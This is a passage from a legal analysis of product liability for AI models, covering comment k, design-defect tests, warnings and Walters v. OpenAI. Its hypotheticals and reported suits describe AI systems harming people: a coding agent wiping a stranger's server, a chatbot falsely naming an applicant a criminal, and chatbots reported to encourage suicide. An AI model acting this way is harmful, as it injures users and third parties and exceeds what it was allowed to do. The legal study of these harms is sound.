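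Courts treat cars differently. A car that is too dangerous for ordinary drivers can be defective even if experts handle it well, because nothing prevents ordinary drivers from buying it. But a doctor is supposed to keep a prescription drug from the 95%, so the 5% can have it without putting anyone else at risk.

The Nebraska judges refused to adopt section 6(c), which they thought had no basis in earlier cases. Under that section, a company could defeat almost any claim by finding one expert to name one group of patients who benefited. It would also protect an acne drug with terrible side effects as fully as a drug for a deadly disease, even if a safer acne drug worked just as well.

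Section 6(c) also relies on doctors and regulators, and Henderson and Twerski themselves describe how both can fail. An average drug label lists seventy side effects, and doctors tend to keep prescribing the drugs they are used to. The FDA depends almost entirely on data from drug companies, and has no regular process for checking whether newer drugs have made an old one obsolete. In 1980 it approved Parlodel for stopping milk production after childbirth. After reports of strokes, it asked the maker in 1989 to stop selling the drug for that use, but the company refused and continued until 1994. Henderson and Twerski conclude that courts should still be able to condemn a drug that nobody ought to take.

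### Blood as a service

Legislatures protected blood suppliers in a different way. A New York court held in 1954 that a hospital giving a transfusion provides a service and does not sell the blood, so strict liability does not apply. The Supreme Court of Illinois disagreed in 1970, in the case of a patient who had caught hepatitis, and the state's legislature responded the next year by declaring the supply of blood to be a service. More than forty states enacted similar laws, known as blood shield statutes. *Zichichi v. Middlesex Memorial Hospital* quotes Connecticut's statute, which provides that blood and tissue "shall not be considered commodities subject to sale or barter".

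At first the suppliers had a strong excuse. When the patients in *Jackson v. Muhlenberg Hospital* sued, no known test could detect the hepatitis virus in blood, and every bottle carried a printed disclaimer. But the Connecticut wording protects a supplier even after a test becomes available, and only negligence law then gives the supplier a legal reason to use it. The potential harm grew with AIDS. Miller, in a law review note on diseases transmitted through blood, describes James Fogo, a haemophiliac who developed AIDS from a clotting product he received before having a tooth pulled. An English court later refused to excuse blood suppliers for infections they could not detect.

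A legislature could do the same for AI by declaring software to be a service. Developers would then escape strict liability without having to show that they could not have prevented the harm.

### Whether general-purpose models qualify

No American court appears to have applied comment k to an AI model. Most product suits over generative AI are at an early stage, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. The closest scholarly proposal, in a Lawfare article, is to regulate AI the way the United States regulates drugs and medical devices. Developers would have to pass a strict FDA-style review before sale and would still face product liability afterwards, without the exemption that comment k provides for drugs.

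A developer that wanted the exemption could build an argument from the wording of comment k and from the reasons that courts and scholars have given for protecting drugs:

- Nobody can design the harm out of the product.
- The product does more good than harm.
- Someone competent checked it before it went on sale.
- The people at risk are the people who benefit.
- A warning lets them choose whether to take the risk.

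Three hypothetical cases can test these premises. A woman asks a chatbot about her medicine and gets a harmful answer. A coding agent, a model that writes and runs software by itself, wipes the files on a stranger's server. A chatbot falsely tells an employer that a named job applicant has a criminal conviction. The applicant's claim would be for defamation. Section 402A covers only physical harm to people and property, so comment k could apply to his claim only by analogy.

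Some errors in each case may well be impossible to prevent with present knowledge. But courts had a special reason for not second-guessing the design of drugs. A changed molecule is a new drug, and Henderson and Twerski estimate that approval usually takes ten to fifteen years and that bringing a new drug to market costs $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion. A court that considers an alternative drug has to guess whether the FDA would have approved it. In Toner's case, Lederle would have committed a crime by selling the alternative vaccine without a licence.

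A developer can usually add a filter or restrict a model without anyone's approval. It can make a coding agent ask before deleting files, or make a chatbot decline to discuss the criminal records of private people. The developer may argue that an agent that keeps asking for permission saves its user little time. This is a fair argument, and comment k allows it, but the developer has to make it separately for each restriction. It cannot show that a particular error was unavoidable just by pointing out that no model is perfect.

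**Weighing the benefit.** The rabies vaccine had one use, so Prosser could easily compare its benefit with its risk. A general-purpose model has many uses, and if a court weighs their combined benefit against one kind of error, the benefit will nearly always be greater. The Nebraska judges' comparison of an acne drug with a drug for a deadly disease suggests looking at each use separately. Answering health questions may do a great deal of good, especially for people who cannot see a doctor, and coding agents save their users a lot of work. When a model falsely says that someone has a criminal conviction, the proper comparison is with the benefit of answering questions about people at all, just as a vaccine's side effects are compared with the benefit of the vaccine. Even so, a model that discussed politicians' records but declined to discuss those of job applicants would keep much of that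 benefit.

The FDA and the prescribing doctor both check a drug before a patient takes it. Developers don't need approval from any American agency to release a general-purpose model. Ramakrishnan observes that society relies heavily on the developers of the most advanced models to find and understand the risks of their own products, and calls for government bodies or neutral experts to make sure that they do. The FDA also relies on data from drug companies, but it can refuse to license a drug, as it did with the alternative whooping cough vaccine.

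In Henderson and Twerski's comparison, a general-purpose model is more like a car than a drug, because no expert decides which people it is safe for. A hospital that gives the model only to trained nurses acts more like a prescribing doctor. A programmer who reviews a coding agent's work also provides some check, although people buy agents partly to avoid reviewing every step.

**Who bears the risk.** The woman who asked about her medicine hoped to benefit from the answer, but the owner of the wiped server and the job applicant were not users. A defender of the exemption could point out that even in drug cases, the injured person was not always the user. The plaintiffs in the DES cases had never taken the drug themselves, and California still applied comment k. But their mothers had taken it to prevent a miscarriage, so the daughters were at least among the people the drug was supposed to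 help. By contrast, nobody ran the coding agent to help the stranger whose files it wiped.

The stranger and the job applicant also had no warning and no chance to refuse. In the later case of *Carlin v. Superior Court*, the Supreme Court of California repeated its view that a user must have the option of not using a product or of using it in a way that minimises the danger. A person who does not know that the model is running has neither option.

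Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, doubts that a chatbot user's choice is a real one. Companies do not always have to disclose that they use AI, many courts do not let people accept risks described only in broad terms, and a user may not understand the dangers even if a label lists them. A developer could reply that a rabies patient did not know whether the vaccine would injure him either, but the patient did know that the alternative was death. A developer might also compare a newly released model to the experimental drugs Prosser mentioned, whose safety nobody can assure. But federal law requires informed consent from people who receive experimental drugs, and a chatbot's terms of service are a weak substitute.

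The health chatbot therefore has the best case for an exemption, particularly when used in a hospital. The coding agent and the false conviction do not meet the conditions on risk and choice, even if the developer could not have prevented either error.

### What a developer would have to prove

The hospital dosing example shows what each version of the exemption would do. In that example, a $1 million dose check prevents eight of ten yearly injuries, and spending another $6 million on pharmacists prevents one more.

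Under Idaho's version, a developer that left out the dose check could not show that there was no feasible safer alternative. It would lose the defence and could be strictly liable for all ten injuries. A developer that installed the check would have to prove three things about the two injuries that remained:

- It gave the hospital adequate warning of dosing errors.
- The tool's benefits clearly outweighed its remaining risks.
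- No affordable change known at the time would have prevented more injuries.

The option of using pharmacists would not defeat the defence in Idaho, where courts consider cost. The outcome is less clear in Nebraska, where the test is whether the product was incapable of being made safer.

The table gives the developer's total yearly cost, including precautions and damages, if it has warned properly. The first column assumes Idaho's approach to cost. The middle column follows California, where patients can still sue for negligence. The last column applies a stricter immunity, under which patients can sue only over warnings and faulty manufacture.

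| Precautions taken | Case-by-case exemption | Blanket exemption, negligence claims allowed | Blanket exemption, no design or negligence claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5 million | $4 million | $0 |
| Dose check | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Dose check and pharmacists | $7 million | $7 million | $7 million |

The developer benefits from leaving out the dose check only under the last version. A Californian exemption would still give it a good reason to install the check if injured patients could prove negligence, which is doubtful when the developer holds the evidence. California's legislature has shown little sympathy for blanket defences in a related area. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) describes the state's AB 316, a law on defences that blame an AI system's autonomy, as part of a trend against accepting "AI did it" as a blanket defence.

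A case-by-case exemption would add less to existing law than developers might hope. The Idaho judges admitted that their test differs little from asking whether the company designed and marketed the product reasonably, and most American courts already judge designs in much the same way. The main difference is that in an ordinary design case the patient must usually show that a better design existed, while under comment k the developer must show that none did, which Henderson and Twerski call the unenviable task of proving a negative. A developer may therefore be better off without the exemption in a state that already uses a reasonableness test. The exemption would help more in a state like Nebraska, where a patient can start by showing only that a product was more dangerous than consumers expected.

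The Californian judges measured a drug company's knowledge at the time of distribution, because that is when the maker gives up control of the product. This fits a model that people download and run themselves. But a developer that runs a model on its own servers keeps control of it and can change or withdraw it at any time. Under the same reasoning, that developer would be judged by what experts knew on the day the nurse asked her question, which could be many months after the model's release.

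Idaho's expiry rule should push developers to keep up with research, but a developer may keep the exemption by never looking for a way to prevent the last two injuries. If it finds one, it must adopt it or lose the exemption. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of liability to discourage the most advanced developers from investigating and disclosing risks that are still poorly understood. The Idaho judges guarded against deliberate ignorance by holding sellers to the knowledge of experts in their field. That works well when independent scientists study a drug, but less well when most of what anyone knows about a model comes from the company that built it.

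## Tests for a defective design

An injured person who cannot prove carelessness may still win by showing that a model's design is defective. This is a product liability claim, so a court must first accept that the model is a product. American judges have so far considered that question only in the early stages of litigation.

### Product or service

The best-known ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in 2024. Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app whose users chat with invented characters. The companies argued that the app was a service, but Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let the product liability claims go ahead. *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026) explains that she treated the app as a product so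 far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

Conway was ruling on a motion to dismiss. At that stage, according to The Dispatch, a judge assumes that all the allegations are true and decides only whether the plaintiff could win on those facts. In July 2025 the court refused to certify the ruling for an early appeal. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and that the court dismissed the case but gave them 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the suit. No jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeal court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

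Her distinction could weaken the claims of people hurt by a hallucination. A wrong dose is information, and a developer will say that it belongs with the "ideas or expressions". The patient would have to reply that the claim is about a design choice, such as training that rewards the model for guessing. It is an open question whether courts will accept that reply.

The largest group of cases is in California, where a court in February 2026 coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. According to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. To coordinate the suits, the court had only to find that they shared questions of law and fact, so McWaters and Stubblefield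 read too much into the title when they take it as a sign that courts are willing to embrace product liability arguments. In October, Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reported that four more suits were expected to join the group. The court does not appear to have ruled yet on whether ChatGPT is a product.

Developers are contesting the point in other courts too. Google argued in May 2026 that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are not a suitable target for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). In three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI told a federal court that ChatGPT cannot be a product, "much less a defective one", in the words of Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. A federal judge in San Francisco let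 another suit, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, continue in April 2026, but he decided only whether to wait for a similar case in the state courts, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

The nearest precedents concern other software, and they conflict. In 2023 a California state judge held that social media platforms are not products, while a federal judge in the same state allowed product claims about particular features. A Missouri appeal court held in 2025 that a ride-hailing app is a product. In March 2026 a California jury found against Meta and YouTube over features that a young woman said had addicted her. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* makes clear that the jury found the companies negligent, so the verdict does not show that a jury would hold a careful company liable, even though the law firm Epstein Becker Green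 describes the jury as applying "product liability logic".

If a model is a service, the plaintiff has to prove negligence, and she may argue for a professional's standard of care. An insurer suing OpenAI in Illinois has taken this approach, alleging that ChatGPT practised law without a licence. Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that one label for all AI will usually be unworkable and that different uses and harms need different rules. Even a court that calls models products could not apply product liability in every case because, as Ramakrishnan points out, it covers only products that a firm sells or distributes commercially. A model that hurts someone while its developer is using it internally is not covered, and a model that a developer gives away with no commercial motive is almost certainly not covered either.

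### The two tests

Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The plaintiff does not have to explain how the product works or how to improve it. For example, an ordinary consumer knows without an engineer's help that a parked car should not explode.

The test works badly when people have no settled idea of how safe a product should be, as with a new kind of software. It also works badly for third parties. Ramakrishnan cites a case in which someone made a weapon from a company's fertiliser. The court dismissed the victims' claim partly because they could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. A court might likewise tell the victims of a cyberattack that the coding agent behind it did what its user expected.

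Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. The Restatement (Third) requires a reasonable alternative design, which makes the test a comparison between designs. A narrow exception covers highly dangerous products with very little social value, but a general-purpose model is unlikely to qualify.

California allows either test. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978), falling timber injured a man operating a high-lift loader on a building site. The Supreme Court of California held that a plaintiff can win by proving that a product failed to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect. A plaintiff can instead prove that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Ramakrishnan quotes the state's current jury instruction, which tells jurors to consider how serious and how likely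 the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design's cost and disadvantages would have been.

The same court narrowed the consumer expectations test in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994). Jurors may rely on it only if the everyday experience of ordinary users is enough to show that the product was not safe. In more technical cases they must weigh risks and benefits. Jurors could probably apply consumer expectations to a chatbot that urges a teenager to kill himself, but they would have to weigh risks and benefits to decide how high a model's confidence should be before it answers a medical question.

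### When a low threshold is a defect

A model's abstention threshold is the confidence level below which it declines to answer. Raising the threshold prevents some harmful answers but also withholds some useful ones, so this change suits a risk-utility comparison well.

All the figures in this example are invented. A health chatbot receives a million questions. A useful answer is worth $20 to the person who gets it, and a serious injury costs $500,000.

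| Threshold | Useful answers | Serious injuries | Value of useful answers | Cost of injuries | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900,000 | 40 | $18 million | $20 million | −$2 million |
| 0.5 | 850,000 | 16 | $17 million | $8 million | $9 million |
| 0.75 | 750,000 | 6 | $15 million | $3 million | $12 million |
| 0.9 | 500,000 | 4 | $10 million | $2 million | $8 million |

Suppose the developer chose a threshold of 0.5. Raising it to 0.75 would prevent ten injuries, costing $5 million in total, and withhold 100,000 useful answers, worth $2 million in total. The design is therefore defective. Now suppose the developer chose 0.75. Raising it to 0.9 would prevent two more injuries, costing $1 million in total, but withhold useful answers worth $5 million. This design is not defective, and the six people it injures have no claim under this test.

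The result depends on comparing the design with its best alternative. A chatbot set at 0.5 does $17 million of good and $8 million of harm, so a jury that weighed only these totals would approve it even though a better setting was available. California's jury instruction reduces this danger by listing the alternative design among the factors, but the question for jurors is still whether the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

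It also depends on the $20, which is the hardest figure to establish. The step from 0.5 to 0.75 withholds 100,000 answers to save $5 million, so it is worth taking only if a useful answer is worth less than $50. If neither side can prove what an answer is worth, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. In a state that follows the Restatement (Third), the patient would probably lose. In California, she would win if she showed that the design caused her injury, because the developer would then have to prove that the benefits were greater and could not.

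If the developer objects that a higher threshold would also make the chatbot refuse harmless questions about recipes or football, the plaintiff can propose raising it only for medical questions. The developer would then have to show that the model could not reliably recognise those questions, or that doing so would cost too much. This would be difficult, since a model can usually tell a question about chest pain from one about football.

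### The choice of comparison

The example compares one model at different settings. In a real case, the parties may propose other comparisons, and each is evidence of something different.

A rival model that makes fewer errors is good evidence that fewer errors were possible. But in Artificial Analysis's test, Gemini 4 Carbon gave far fewer wrong answers than Claude Opus 5.5 and also fewer right ones, so a jury could not treat it as the same product with a flaw removed. The plaintiff's case would be stronger if she could show that Anthropic could have used Google's way of discouraging guesses without reducing the number of right answers its own model gave.

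**Another version of the same model.** If an earlier version of the model was safer, the developer knew how to build it and has to explain what users gained from the change. A later version is weaker evidence, since it may depend on a method that nobody had when the injury happened. Federal courts also generally bar plaintiffs from using an improvement made after an injury to prove that the old design was defective, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make improvements.

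**A human professional.** Suppose doctors answering the same million questions would have caused 20 serious injuries. The chatbot set at 0.5 causes 16, so it is safer than the doctors, but it is still defective because a better setting was available at a reasonable cost. Nor is a chatbot defective merely because it makes more mistakes than a doctor. If no better design exists and its users cannot see a doctor, it may still do more good than harm. The doctors' record matters mainly because it shows what would happen to people the chatbot turned away.

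Some people who are refused an answer will see a doctor, others will use a worse source, and others will do nothing. In the example, moving from 0.5 to 0.75 produces a net gain of $3 million. That gain would disappear if more than six of the 100,000 people who lost a useful answer were seriously injured as a result. A developer that argues its errors are better than no answer needs evidence of what people do after a refusal.

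### One victim and a million answers

The risk-utility calculation covers a million answers, but only one of them injured the plaintiff. Mark Geistfeld addressed a similar problem in a 2017 article on self-driving cars. Because the same software drives every car in a fleet, the safety of the design is measured by the whole fleet's record rather than by one crash. Ramakrishnan notes that courts already consider the overall fatality rate of a line of cars in negligence claims against the maker. Judging a design by its overall record does not require tracing how the software reached a particular decision. Abraham and Sharkey likewise argue that the design-defect standard can overcome the "black box" problem.

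Judging a model in this way means that a dreadful error does not prove a defect. The victim of one of the six injuries at the 0.75 setting may have received advice that any nurse would have known was wrong. Her lawyer will want the jury to focus on that advice, but the risk-utility test supports the developer, who will want the jury to look at the other 999,999 answers.

A plaintiff who proves a defect must also prove that it caused her injury. At 0.5 there are 16 injuries, and the better setting would have prevented ten of them. The chance that hers was one of the ten is 62.5%, which meets the civil standard of more likely than not. If the better setting would have prevented only six, the chance would be 37.5%. On those figures alone, all 16 injured people would lose, even though the defective design had injured six of them.

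The developer's records might settle the matter by showing how confident the model was in the answer it gave her. A threshold of 0.75 would have stopped the answer if the model was 60% confident, but not if it was 80% confident. Where no such records exist, Ramakrishnan expects courts to be flexible. He cites *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident then happens, a jury may find that the act caused it.

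### Geistfeld's perfection tax

A developer that chose the best possible threshold would still be liable if a court treated each failure as a malfunction. In July 2026 Geistfeld argued that the Restatement (Third) leads to this result, and that it would discourage developers from adding safeguards. His argument has five steps:

1. Nearly all malfunctions in physical goods come from manufacturing defects, which are departures from the intended design, so the Restatement (Third) defines a malfunction as a departure from what the maker intended too.
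2. This works for an airbag. The maker intends it to inflate when certain physical triggers occur. If it does so and the passenger is still hurt, the airbag has done what the maker intended, and there is no malfunction.
3. Developers write AI safety measures differently. They give the software a goal, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content", so what they intend is the safe outcome itself.
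4. Every harm that the measure was supposed to prevent is therefore a departure from what the developer intended. It counts as a malfunction, however careful the developer was and however unavoidable the failure.
5. The developer is strictly liable for each failure of a safeguard that it chose to add. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax".

In the hospital dosing example, such a tax could change the developer's decision. With the tax, a developer that installs the $1 million dose check also pays $1 million for the two injuries the check misses, for a total of $2 million. A developer without the check has no safeguard that can malfunction, so it pays only if patients prove negligence, which would cost $4 million if all eight succeeded. The developer would still install the check if it expected to pay more than half of that $4 million. Without the tax, it would install the check if it expected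 to pay more than a quarter. The tax therefore does the most damage where negligence is hard to prove, or where a safeguard is so new that no court would blame a developer for leaving it out.

There are two reasons to doubt that courts would impose it. First, a developer could describe its intention differently. If the specification says that a filter should stop 99% of harmful requests, and it does, the remaining 1% is not a departure from the specification. Geistfeld could reply that courts should not make liability depend on how a company words its documents. Second, Ramakrishnan thinks that failures of this kind probably cannot count as manufacturing defects, since every copy of the model shares the flaw.

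Geistfeld would return to section 402A as he believes its drafters understood it. He argues that the section was based on a kind of warranty in tort law, under which a seller is liable for malfunctions that frustrate what consumers expect. According to The ALI Adviser's summary of his article, lawyers widely assume instead that the section was written for manufacturing defects, and the Restatement (Third) therefore discards consumer expectations as a relic. Under Geistfeld's reading, a court would decide whether a safeguard performed more dangerously than consumers would expect, not whether it performed as its developer intended. Adequately warned consumers do not expect a product to be free of all risk, so a harmful answer would not automatically be a malfunction.

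This would remove the tax, but much would then depend on the warning. It would also bring back the problem of third parties, who may have received no warning and have no expectations of the product.

### Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine

Ramakrishnan would rather change negligence law, partly because product liability directs jurors to the finished design, while the complaint is often about what the developer did. Engineers don't choose the numbers inside a model one by one, because training sets them. If a developer released a model after too little testing, or failed to watch for misuse, asking about "an alternative design" may only confuse the jury. In a negligence case, jurors can directly consider what a careful developer would have done.

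The weakness of negligence is that the victim has to prove what the developer did wrong. Ramakrishnan proposes that clear misbehaviour by a model should count as evidence that the developer was negligent. The idea comes from *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine that lets jurors infer negligence from the kind of accident that ordinarily happens only when someone has been careless. A plaintiff who showed that a model had malfunctioned could take her case to the jury without other evidence of a breach of duty, and the jury could find for her but would not have to.

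He suggests two definitions of a malfunction, which courts could use separately or together:

- The model acts much as a person might, in a way that would be seriously unlawful if a person did it, such as a crime or an intentional tort.
- The model violates a clear or concrete expectation of safety held by its user or by third parties.

The second definition resembles Geistfeld's test but expressly includes third parties. Its effect is also weaker, because the developer can still respond with evidence that it took care. Ramakrishnan mentions a stronger version in which the developer would have to prove it was not negligent.

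The doctrine would help victims who cannot find an expert, because most people who understand the leading models work for their developers, used to work for them, or depend on them for access. One objection is that victims who can win without investigating will uncover less about how developers behave. Ramakrishnan replies that they would still have good reason to investigate, since proof of serious wrongdoing can bring punitive damages. For example, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after talking to ChatGPT, have alleged that OpenAI rushed the model to market over the objections of some of its safety researchers.

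### A suicide and a missed diagnosis

Both proposals give a fairly clear result for a chatbot that encourages a user to kill himself. Under Geistfeld's test, the chatbot would almost certainly be defective. Ordinary users do not expect such behaviour, and a notice that the chatbot "can make mistakes" would hardly change that. For Ramakrishnan, this is a central example of a malfunction, and the case brought by the user's family would go to the jury. Under either approach, the family would still have to prove that the conversation caused the death.

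The two tests give different results when the developer took every reasonable precaution. Geistfeld's would make it liable anyway, while under Ramakrishnan's it could win by persuading the jury that it had been careful. Ramakrishnan is open to strict liability for egregious behaviour of this kind, though he doubts it is needed. He has found no case in which a developer defended itself by saying that a model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers instead say they took reasonable precautions, as OpenAI did in its answer to the Raine family. He thinks a company that admitted releasing a model whose egregiously dangerous behaviour it could not control would be inviting punitive damages.

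A plausible but wrong diagnosis is a harder case. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a man's claim that inaccurate advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. In a hypothetical case, a woman tells a chatbot that she has a sore calf and slight breathlessness. It suggests a pulled muscle and anxiety when she actually has a clot, a mistake that good doctors sometimes make too.

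Under Geistfeld's test she would probably lose if the developer had warned her properly, because a warned user expects some wrong diagnoses. Ramakrishnan's doctrine would probably not help her either. An honest misdiagnosis is not a crime or an intentional tort, and people do not clearly expect a chatbot to recognise every clot. The result might be different if she had described crushing chest pain and the chatbot had told her not to call an ambulance, because many users would expect a health chatbot to get at least that right.

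Some invented figures show why encouraging suicide is good evidence of a developer's carelessness and a wrong diagnosis is not. Suppose four out of five developers are careful. In every 1,000 diagnoses, a careful developer's model gets five wrong and a careless developer's model gets six wrong. If each of the five models makes 1,000 diagnoses, the careless developer's model will make only six of the 26 errors, or 23%. Now suppose a careful developer's model encourages suicide once in ten million conversations and a careless developer's model does so 100 times. If each model has ten million conversations, the careless developer's model will account for 100 of the 104 cases, or 96%.

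It is therefore reasonable to infer negligence only from behaviour that careful developers have almost eliminated. Hallucinations remain common even in good models, so a single one is weak evidence that the developer was negligent. The woman with the clot would need evidence that a different threshold, or some other affordable change, would have caught more cases like hers, and the developer has most of that evidence.

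## Warnings and disclaimers

Most chatbots display a short notice that they can make mistakes. If a user is harmed by relying on a wrong dose or a missed diagnosis, the developer will cite that notice. A court then has to decide whether the notice satisfied the developer's duty to warn, and whether a user who ignored it should bear part of the loss.

### What the duty to warn requires

A jury decides whether a product's warnings were reasonable, and In Compliance Magazine's *The Duty to Warn* calls this an extremely subjective test. Courts generally ask whether the warning was noticeable, described the danger and its seriousness, and told people how to avoid it.

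A warning can be inadequate because it is not specific enough. In *Wyeth v. Levine*, Diana Levine lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinician injected her with Phenergan, an anti-nausea drug. The label mentioned the risk of gangrene, but Levine argued that it should have told clinicians to use a slow drip instead of a direct injection. A Vermont jury found the warning inadequate. In 2009 the US Supreme Court upheld her award, even though the FDA had approved the label.

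A plaintiff must also show that a better warning would have prevented her injury. This is hard to prove, so many courts presume that she would have followed an adequate warning unless the company shows otherwise. Comment j to section 402A gives companies a similar presumption by letting a seller that gives a warning assume that people will read and heed it. Neither presumption rests on evidence of how people behave. In a chatbot case, the logs may contain some. If a user had ignored twenty specific warnings in the same conversation, the developer could argue that one more would have made no difference.

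Comment j also provides that a product is not defective if it is safe when people follow its warning. The Restatement (Third) rejects that rule. FindLaw's *New Warnings About Product Liability* describes a man who mounted a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim, although he had seen a prominent warning with a picture of an exploding tyre. The tyre exploded and left him with permanent brain damage. His lawyer argued that the maker should have used a safer design that other companies already sold, and the Texas Supreme Court upheld the man's claim. By the same reasoning, a notice that nurses must check every dose would not excuse a developer that left out an affordable automatic check.

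The duty to warn can continue after a sale. In a lift-truck case on the legal site Justia, the plaintiff argued that the manufacturer should have warned a factory after a similar accident killed an operator there in 1977. The trial judge told the jury that the manufacturer had no "continuing duty to warn". The Restatement (Third) now recognises such a duty if the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk, can identify and reach the people who need the warning, and has no good reason to think they already know. Those people must also be able to act on the warning, and the risk must be great enough to justify the burden of giving it. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers can easily meet these conditions because it can show every user a message the same day. Reaching people who have downloaded a model is much harder.

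### The learned intermediary rule

Drug companies usually warn the doctor instead of the patient. The doctor acts as a "learned intermediary" who can weigh the drug's risks for a particular patient and explain them. A federal appeals court introduced the term in *Sterling Drug v. Cornish* in 1966. A clear majority of states now accept that a company can meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor, but only if that warning is adequate.

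Courts have made exceptions where the doctor does not really play this role. In a mass vaccination, for example, there may be no one to assess each patient, so some courts have required the company to warn patients directly. Some have done the same for contraceptives, which patients often choose for themselves. Courts disagree more about whether to make an exception for products advertised to the public. In 2008 a federal court in New Mexico reasoned that such advertising had undermined the justification for the rule, but other courts have declined to make the exception.

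A drug maker can warn the prescribing doctor, who then advises the patient. The developer of a public chatbot has no such professional to warn, so it has to warn the user. In a hospital, a nurse who uses an AI system can act as the intermediary only if she knows roughly as much about the system as a doctor would learn about a drug from its label.

### What a label for a model would contain

A drug label lists side effects and gives figures for how often many of them occur, but a chatbot's notice usually doesn't give comparable information about its errors. An equivalent label would describe the kinds of error, give error rates for particular tasks, and name the situations in which errors are most common. The model could also show its confidence in each answer, whereas a drug label can't estimate the risk for an individual patient.

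A hypothetical example shows how useful this information is. A hospital's tool answers 1,000 dosing questions, 800 about adults with healthy kidneys and 200 about children on dialysis. It gets four of the adults' doses and 16 of the children's doses wrong. A nurse needs three minutes to check an answer and always catches the error if there is one.

| What the nurse knows | Answers she checks | Time | Errors she catches |
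|---|---|---|---|
| The tool can make mistakes | All 1,000 | 50 hours | 20 |
| The tool can make mistakes | 100 at random | 5 hours | About 2 |
| Error rates by task | The 200 about children on dialysis | 10 hours | 16 |
| The tool's confidence in each answer | The 100 with the lowest confidence | 5 hours | 15 |

The last row assumes that 15 of the errors are among the 100 least confident answers. If the model's confidence is badly calibrated, the display could do harm by leading the nurse not to check a wrong dose.

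Developers can measure error rates before release, so they cannot easily excuse a vague notice by saying that the rates are unknown. They have a better excuse for not covering every use, because a general-purpose model has too many. It would be reasonable for the developer to publish error rates for common high-risk tasks and for a hospital using the model to test it on its own patients. Both would have to repeat their tests when the model changed. Neither could list a behaviour that nobody had imagined, but the duty to warn after sale could apply once somebody observed it.

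### *Walters v. OpenAI*

The main American ruling on AI disclaimers came in a defamation case. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun website, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. When he pasted in parts of the complaint, the chatbot summarised them accurately, according to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*. He then gave it a link to the complaint. It replied that it could not open the link, but after further requests it invented a summary in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of fraud and embezzlement. Riehl established within about 90 minutes that the summary was false, and he never published it.

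Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason granted summary judgment for the company, which means that Walters lost without a trial. Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, quotes her order at length and identifies three grounds:

- The output was not defamatory, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact without checking.
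- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. He needed evidence of negligence and, because he was a public figure, also of "actual malice", which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding the truth.
- Walters had no damages to recover. He conceded that he had suffered no actual harm, and he had not asked for the retraction that Georgia requires before a court can award punitive damages.

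The disclaimers mattered to the first two grounds. In deciding what the output meant, the judge relied on OpenAI's general notices, Riehl's own experience of the chatbot's "flat-out fictional responses", and more specific warnings. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) reports that ChatGPT had told Riehl it could not read the link and had no information about the period in which the complaint was filed. In deciding fault, the judge counted "robust and recurrent warnings" and OpenAI's efforts to reduce hallucination as part of the company's reasonable care.

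OpenAI would probably have won even without the disclaimers. Walters had no damages and offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. He argued instead that OpenAI was negligent to release a chatbot it knew would hallucinate. Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, because a developer would have to pay for any mistaken output however much care it took. Her reasoning applies directly to errors that developers cannot eliminate, but a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

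Goldman observes that if such disclaimers are enough to defeat defamation claims, there is little point in bringing any. But Riehl was an unusually well-informed reader. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* lists harder pending cases, including ones involving users who did not know that models hallucinate and companies that ignored repeated complaints. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, adds that as people come to trust AI more, courts will find it harder to assume that a reasonable user doubts its output. A developer that advertises its model's accuracy contributes to that trust.

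Walters never saw the warnings, but they could still protect him, because a false accusation does little damage if the reader doesn't believe it. This protection is weaker for a job applicant whom a chatbot falsely describes as a convicted criminal. The employer may reject him without checking, since checking takes time and there are other candidates. When a coding agent wipes a stranger's server, the damage is the same whatever the agent's user believed.

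### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

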